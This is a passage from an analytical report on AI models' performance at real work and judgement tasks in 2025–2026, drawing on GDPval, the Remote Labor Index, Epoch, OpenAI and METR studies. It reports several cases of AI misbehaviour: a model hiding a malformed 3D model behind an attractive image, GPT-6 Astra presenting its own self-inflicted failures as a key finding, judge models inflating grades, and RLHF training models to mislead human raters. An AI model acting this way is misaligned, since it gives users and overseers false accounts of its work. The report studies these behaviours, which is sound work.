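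| Model | Success rate | Speed-up with no review | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Using GPT-4o would have slowed professionals down, even though it worked 327 times as fast as they did. If GPT-5 had succeeded 80% of the time, they would have worked about twice as fast with it. Even if it had always succeeded, they would have worked only 3.6 times as fast, unless they also checked its work less carefully.

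The calculation understates the models' usefulness in one way, because it treats every loss as work that must be redone from scratch. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often found its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis. But the calculation also leaves out the harm from such mistakes, which could easily outweigh the time saved.

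GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than most office work. Each prompt contains all the information needed, and no task involves talking to anyone or using a company's private software. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

GDPx, a newer benchmark, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out industries like government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests like GDPval pick fields by their share of the economy, although AI's value is concentrated in a few of them. GDPx's selection is sensible for comparing the most expensive models, but poor for finding out how much of the economy AI could take over,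 because it excludes the fields where AI is expected to matter least.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, according to "Remote Labor Index" by Mazeika and colleagues. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in just over a year.

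Better models may not account for all of this rise, because the set-up improved too. For the results published by July, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until that agent accepted it. They also budgeted $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

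At a score of 41.3%, most projects still need people, and some of the failures in the July results fell far short of what the client needed. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those made by earlier AI models, but its prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

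Someone has to open the 3D file to catch that trick, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety still uses human evaluators. The center built an AI judge and tuned it so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one. On two newer models, the judge's pass rate was far too high.

| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
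| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly (its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90). An AI judge has to use professional software to inspect the work properly, and today's agents are weak at that.

Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. The models failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. In GDPval, by contrast, models won less often on longer tasks. A time horizon can therefore fairly summarize a model's ability at one kind of work but be almost useless for judging its ability at another.

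### An employer's own tasks

Employees usually get less explanation of a task than freelancers do, because they already know what their employer wants. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get the best agents of the time to do his own job, and they failed every task. Epoch has since turned this into a regular test, using tasks its staff often do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to find the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch marks the results against the rubric it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

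*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six leading models in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. If an employee had submitted any of those tasks, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

Work can satisfy many items on a rubric and still mislead anyone who relies on it, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model is two thirds of the way to doing the job. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put far too much into a graphic, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. In general, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

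In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders of Epoch's capability index. None of the six met Epoch's standard either.

This result is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task that a model learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The test is a good record of what AI can't yet do at Epoch, but it doesn't measure what share of Epoch's work AI can do.

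### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes estimates of how often agents finish real tasks from OpenAI's researchers without human help. The estimates in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For comparison, the last column shows what METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts for tasks of three and six hours.

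| Time a person would need | OpenAI's agents, March | OpenAI's agents, October | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 60% |

The agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But in October it was still well below the rate METR's tests would suggest for a model eight months older.

Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% result is in programming, where benchmark scores are among the highest.

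OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The agents have improved more than the figures indicate if researchers now give them harder tasks, and less if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

Agents that need help half the time can still be very useful. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

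### Are horizons at work 33 times shorter?

Naam uses OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly wrong. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% horizon METR would be expected to measure, then compares it with the companies' internal 80% horizons. The estimated METR horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

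Naam also estimates that the leading models of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. This is plausible, because a curve of METR's type that passes through the October success rates of 46% and 35% has an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, although this means extending the curve far below two hours.

One of his three objections is that the capabilities index may not be the right measure. The conversion does add uncertainty, and METR's curve is least reliable for 80% horizons. But METR also directly measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes, even though the agents OpenAI used in October were newer. A better measure could therefore shrink the gap a lot, but is unlikely to close it.

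Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. This could affect the 133-fold figure, which compares OpenAI's data with the leading models, but not the 33-fold figure, which uses only OpenAI's models. Naam can't make the same comparison for Anthropic because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticises it for this. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic doesn't supply these data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so that evidence might not resolve the question.

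The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The curve through OpenAI's figures would then give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes for the possible tasks, instead of 17, so impossible tasks could explain a factor of about two.

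Familiarity with the work may explain more of the gap than any of these. OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who knows the company's code, whereas METR times newcomers. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold.

Forecasts depend most on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would move a forecast date back by only about a year and a half if horizons grow tenfold a year. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, though, and the comparison is only fair if researchers gave agents a similar mix of tasks throughout.

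### People working with AI

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that agents do alone. Most people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves, and a randomised trial is the best way to measure how much AI helps them.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Later that year, METR (2025) suggested that benchmark scores might give a more favorable picture than the trial partly because automated scoring can't easily measure things like the quality of documentation.

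In August 2025 METR began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study, and they now took 18% less time with AI than without it (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden it. The study therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most, so it probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more developers away. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

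METR then tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone spent eight hours speeding up the same script, which fine-tuned an AI model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

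The pilot can't show how fast people would have been without AI. It also used only one task, speeding up code, which AI does unusually well, partly because a computer can measure every improvement.

A natural experiment with some of the same tools had a very different result. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, but Yining Hua of Harvard found that the rate at which projects merged these developers' work barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably increase merged work either, but starting to use a coding agent at all made a much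 bigger difference.

The findings of the pilot and the natural experiment could both be right. METR measured how quickly people improved one piece of code, while Hua counted finished changes, a number that also depends on how quickly other people review them. Developers with a better model may attempt bigger changes without increasing the number they finish. And because the interruption was so short, some of the work merged during it may have been started with Fable 5.

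### Medicine and teaching

AI can diagnose simulated cases more accurately than doctors. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

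These cases are closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Real patients, though, may forget a symptom or refuse a test, and doctors also examine people, treat them and take responsibility for the outcome. The study is strong evidence that AI can diagnose well from good information, but it can't show how many of a doctor's working hours AI could replace.

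Trials of AI tutors with real students have had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, according to Google DeepMind's "Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone..." (June 2026). In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains, similar to those without it, and students seldom used the tutor, according to Oreopoulos and Low's "One Click Away" (August 2026). At an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to "The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring..." by Liu and colleagues (October 2026).

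The models' knowledge of the subject is unlikely to explain these differences, since leading models had mastered school mathematics well before 2026. The results seem to depend more on whether a teacher leads the lesson and whether students use the tutor to learn or to avoid learning, and testing the model alone can't measure either.

### Whether scores rank models correctly

Models with much higher benchmark scores usually do better at real work too. The newest models lead both the capability index and the Remote Labor Index, and the models of 2025 are far behind on both.

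Small differences in benchmark scores are much less informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models tied on Epoch's own work. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by about 2 points on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the adapted harness, but Fable 5.2 succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects.

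Scores in the relevant subject are a better guide than overall scores. When Lee calculated the index from software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, although Astra was ahead overall. Kan and colleagues, at a different organisation and using different tasks, found a similar weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on GDPx as a whole but was poor at software engineering.

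This evidence covers only a few models, many of them from two companies. It supports using scores to shortlist models, but an employer should still test the leading ones on its own work.

### How much work a model can do

GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch's rubric, but Epoch judged none of its work on those tasks good enough to accept. It succeeded on about 21% of the freelance projects. All three figures are accurate, but none measures the share of human work that Astra can do. Partial credit makes a model's work look nearly finished, while pass/fail grading gives no credit for work that needs only an hour of repairs.

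Besides a model's success rate, an employer would need to know how long its work takes to check and how long the same work takes by hand. Under GDPval's formula, if the model's own working time is negligible, trying it first saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time to do the work by hand. For GDPval, that threshold was about 27%.

Whether a model saves time depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as how often it succeeds. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the freelance projects. At that rate, if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, people who try the model first and do the work themselves when it fails are about 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI. If checking takes half as long, they are about 9% slower.

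The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which agents updated or sped up old scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to checking the results, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much people gain by choosing which tasks to delegate. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring training runs would make people 3.2 times as fast at that task, while its 25% success rate at writing the code that serves models would make them only 1.2 times as fast.

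## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement

Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, where a computer can quickly verify the result. Judgement tasks, such as choosing a scientist's next project or deciding whether to settle a legal case, can only be assessed by a skilled person, often slowly and with disagreement. Every broad definition of AGI includes judgement tasks, from OpenAI's charter to Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties.

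If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, companies could reach AGI while training mostly on code and mathematics. If it doesn't, they will need another source of feedback for a large part of human work. Most benchmark scores can't show which is true because they also come from checkable tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out.

### What is missing when the task is a research choice

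Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two of them pass the tests. A common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt by how far it falls above or below the average of the eight. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely. If the tests take a minute to run, one machine can score about 260,000 attempts in six months.

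A research project can take six months and produce one result, which is weak evidence of whether the project was a good choice. Suppose good research directions succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 20%. If a laboratory tries one of each, there is a 24% chance that only the good one succeeds (0.3 × 0.8) and a 14% chance that only the poor one does (0.2 × 0.7). The rest of the time, both succeed or both fail. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the laboratory would need about 290 projects of each kind. Even then, a failure wouldn't show whether the idea was wrong or someone had carried it out badly.

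People acquire research judgement from relatively few projects, so frequent, clear results can't be the only way to learn it. They also learn from supervisors' criticism and other people's mistakes. Developers try to give models something similar, usually with grading rubrics, models that act as judges, or human ratings.

A rubric breaks quality into items that are easier to assess. For a research plan, these might include a comparison group and a realistic budget. But the rubric's author has to know in advance what good work looks like, and a plan can satisfy every item while addressing a question that nobody needs answered. On Epoch's tasks, the best models met most of the rubric without producing any acceptable work. If developers use a rubric as a training reward, the model may also learn to earn points in ways the rubric's author never intended.

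Model judges are cheap and can assess work that no rubric covers. However, according to SecurityLab's *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов* (2026), a Russian news report, METR found that models' grades agreed fairly well with its researchers' grades when the work came from a weaker model, but were inflated when it came from a model as strong as the judge or stronger. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, rated some of GPT-6 Astra's work 0.2 higher than a human expert did, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for a company training its best model, because it has no stronger model to use as the judge.

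How much harm this does depends on which attempts get the extra marks. If a judge adds 0.2 to all eight attempts at a task, the group's average also rises by 0.2 and the training signal doesn't change. If the judge instead adds 0.4 to the half that sound most convincing, the average inflation is the same, but the model learns to sound convincing. The average METR found could come from either pattern.

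Human raters can also mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. In "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human-style feedback, then had people check the answers in limited time. The training made the models more persuasive but no better at the tasks, and people accepted more wrong answers. Giving raters more time would help, but it makes each rating more expensive.

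### METR's judgement tasks

For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added 36 harder tasks in 12 categories to 222 from its earlier set. Some of these tested judgement relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use to study AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to SecurityLab, METR found none of the designs informative enough to include in its report. The models kept designing familiar tests with automatically checkable answers, even when METR specifically asked for something else.

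Reinforcement learning may have caused this by giving the models a lot of practice with checkable tests. But most published evaluations also use checkable tests, so the models may have picked up the habit in pretraining.

The models did improve at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Both can be true because a design can be passable without being informative enough for METR to use. METR's grade is the better measure of the models' progress.

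In another task, models rated criticisms of philosophical arguments. The best models did better than METR's estimate for experts with five minutes per argument, but no public model matched experts with 15 minutes. Newsroom America's report that the models fell short of human performance makes the result sound more discouraging than it is, because much everyday judgement at work is closer to the five-minute kind. However, decisions such as which research to fund usually get more than 15 minutes' thought.

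Models did much better on checkable tasks in the same update. In programming and optimisation, METR often couldn't find experts who could beat the best models. An earlier evaluation, in June, showed a similar contrast within one model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Mythos 5 also occasionally misread subtle instructions in the software tasks, so the contrast isn't perfect.

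METR's results show that models are currently weaker at judgement than at checkable work, but they can't support the conclusion of Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that AI is improving far more slowly at judgement. Progress on software tasks is measured in hours of human work, whereas progress in designing evaluations is measured with a few verbal grades. Nobody knows how many doublings of task length a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is worth. There are also few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

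### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

A longer record of scores comes from the index described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the index with Anthropic to measure how well models reason about questions that experiment or proof can't settle, such as how to govern advanced AI. The index combines three benchmarks.

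| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that should be logically consistent | 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

ACCoRD might ask one copy of a model how likely A is, and another copy how likely it is that both A and B are true. The second probability should not be higher than the first. Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong, but consistent ones don't show good judgement, since a model that answered 50% both times would pass. DTBench asks about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour, or where the model deals with near copies of itself. A program can mark the answers to both benchmarks, so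 only LMCA tests judgement in the sense that matters here.

LMCA's arguments concern philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, among other topics. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of them, and other researchers rated some of the same arguments independently. Epoch AI explains that the raters used a rubric with seven dimensions, including how strong an argument is, whether it is correct and how central it is to the position, and also gave an overall rating. For a subset of about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them.

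A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Under the usual statistical model of rating errors, this implies that about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the experts' average ratings reflects real differences between arguments, and the rest is noise.

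A correlation doesn't penalise a model for rating every argument too high by the same amount. If experts rate three arguments 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a model rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is perfect. A high LMCA score therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid the inflated grades that METR found. The scores also depend heavily on one person's views. Cooper and colleagues report that human raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, which is reassuring, but people who work on the same questions may share the same blind spots.

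METR (2026) used LMCA in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and METR (2026) used it again for Opus 5.5.

Scores on the whole index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ± 2.1), against an estimated ceiling of 91. Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027 if the trend continues.

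They don't report how closely the index correlates with general capability. The trend line follows each company's most capable model at the time of release, so generally more capable models have clearly tended to score higher on the index too. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which led their companies' models on many other benchmarks, each scored lower on this index than another model from the same company. Fable 5's score also includes Opus 5's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused.

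The rise is good evidence that models can improve at judgement, but not that training on code and mathematics caused the improvement. Companies also improved their pretraining and collected more human ratings between late 2024 and August 2026, and any of these changes could have raised the scores.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Researchers can measure what carries over by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Two experiments from 2025 gave partly different results.

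"Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?" by Maggie Huan and colleagues gives some support to the view that skill at checkable tasks carries over to other kinds of work. The researchers trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. But the researchers also looked at more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried the gains over to other areas.

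Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found clearer limits in "Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective". They applied reinforcement learning to six kinds of task. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but they needed training on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables before they improved much at those. The researchers think this is because models see far more mathematics, code and science during pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may mostly help with judgement in fields where pretraining has already supplied plenty of good examples. It might help more with philosophy, which has a large published literature, than with deciding whether to drop a promising research project, because much less has been written about why laboratories do that.

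Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and nearly all their tests had answer keys. They show how skill carries over from one checkable task to another, so they don't directly test Amodei's claim that it is already carrying over to tasks that can't be checked. A direct test, which AI companies could easily afford, would be to train a copy of a leading model further on code and mathematics alone, then ask experts to compare research plans from the copy and the original without knowing which model wrote which.

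### Does judgement lag, or does it need its own feedback?

On the optimistic reading, judgement improves along with other skills but starts from a lower level. METR's grades for evaluation design and the steady rise of the Conceptual Reasoning Index both fit this reading. So does Anthropic's finding that, when researchers had taken a wrong turn, its newer models suggested a better next step than the researchers' own more often than its older models did.

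*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that ability at tasks that are hard to verify may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly. As with a 20-step task, small gains in each part of a job can suddenly raise the success rate of the whole job. The argument is sound, but someone could use it to explain away any amount of visible failure, so it needs evidence of partial progress. Its author has been building benchmarks to measure that progress.

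The pessimistic view is that judgement needs its own feedback, which more computing power doesn't supply. METR's risk report for February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts", but were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify and they could try many approaches. On this view, learning from checkable tasks makes a model better at searching for solutions that pass a test, which helps little when there is no test.

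A company that accepted the pessimistic reading could still try to buy the feedback. If five people took part in LMCA's discussions, each of the 50 arguments took about 45 minutes of their combined time, on top of the original ratings. At that rate, 100,000 arguments would take 75,000 hours, or about 37 working years, a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Models can also rate more arguments. When Cooper and colleagues gave a model the rubric and three rated arguments against a position, it rated new ones fairly accurately.

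Paid expert feedback is most practical for short pieces of work, such as arguments, summaries and plans. It is much harder to get for choices whose quality becomes clear only after months, because the experts are guessing too. So the pessimists could be right about research strategy even if they are wrong about philosophical arguments.

It also means rising scores on a known judgement test won't settle the disagreement. Once a company trains a model on rated arguments, the model's LMCA score should rise whichever reading is correct. The patterns in the table would be more informative.

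| What to measure | If judgement rises with everything else | If it needs its own feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a new judgement test in a field where companies have not trained on expert ratings | Rise with general capability from the start | Stay low until companies train for that field |
| Judgement of models with the same pretraining but more reinforcement learning on code and mathematics | Improves | Barely changes |
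| Inflated grades for work by equally strong models | Shrink with each generation | Persist, because each new judge faces stronger work |
| AI-designed evaluations once LMCA is near its ceiling | METR starts using them | METR still rejects most of them |

Companies are best placed to make the second comparison because they know what went into each stage of training. Anthropic could start with three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that had the same pretraining loss but rising capability scores. If their LMCA scores also rose, the improvement probably came from training after pretraining, and Anthropic could check how much of that training used human ratings.

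Outsiders can check whether a new model inflates grades, without knowing how it was trained, by having the model and experts mark the same work by its closest rivals. If models become reliable judges of work as good as their own, companies will have a cheap source of feedback for many judgement tasks. The pessimistic reading will then matter much less, even if it was right about the models of 2026.
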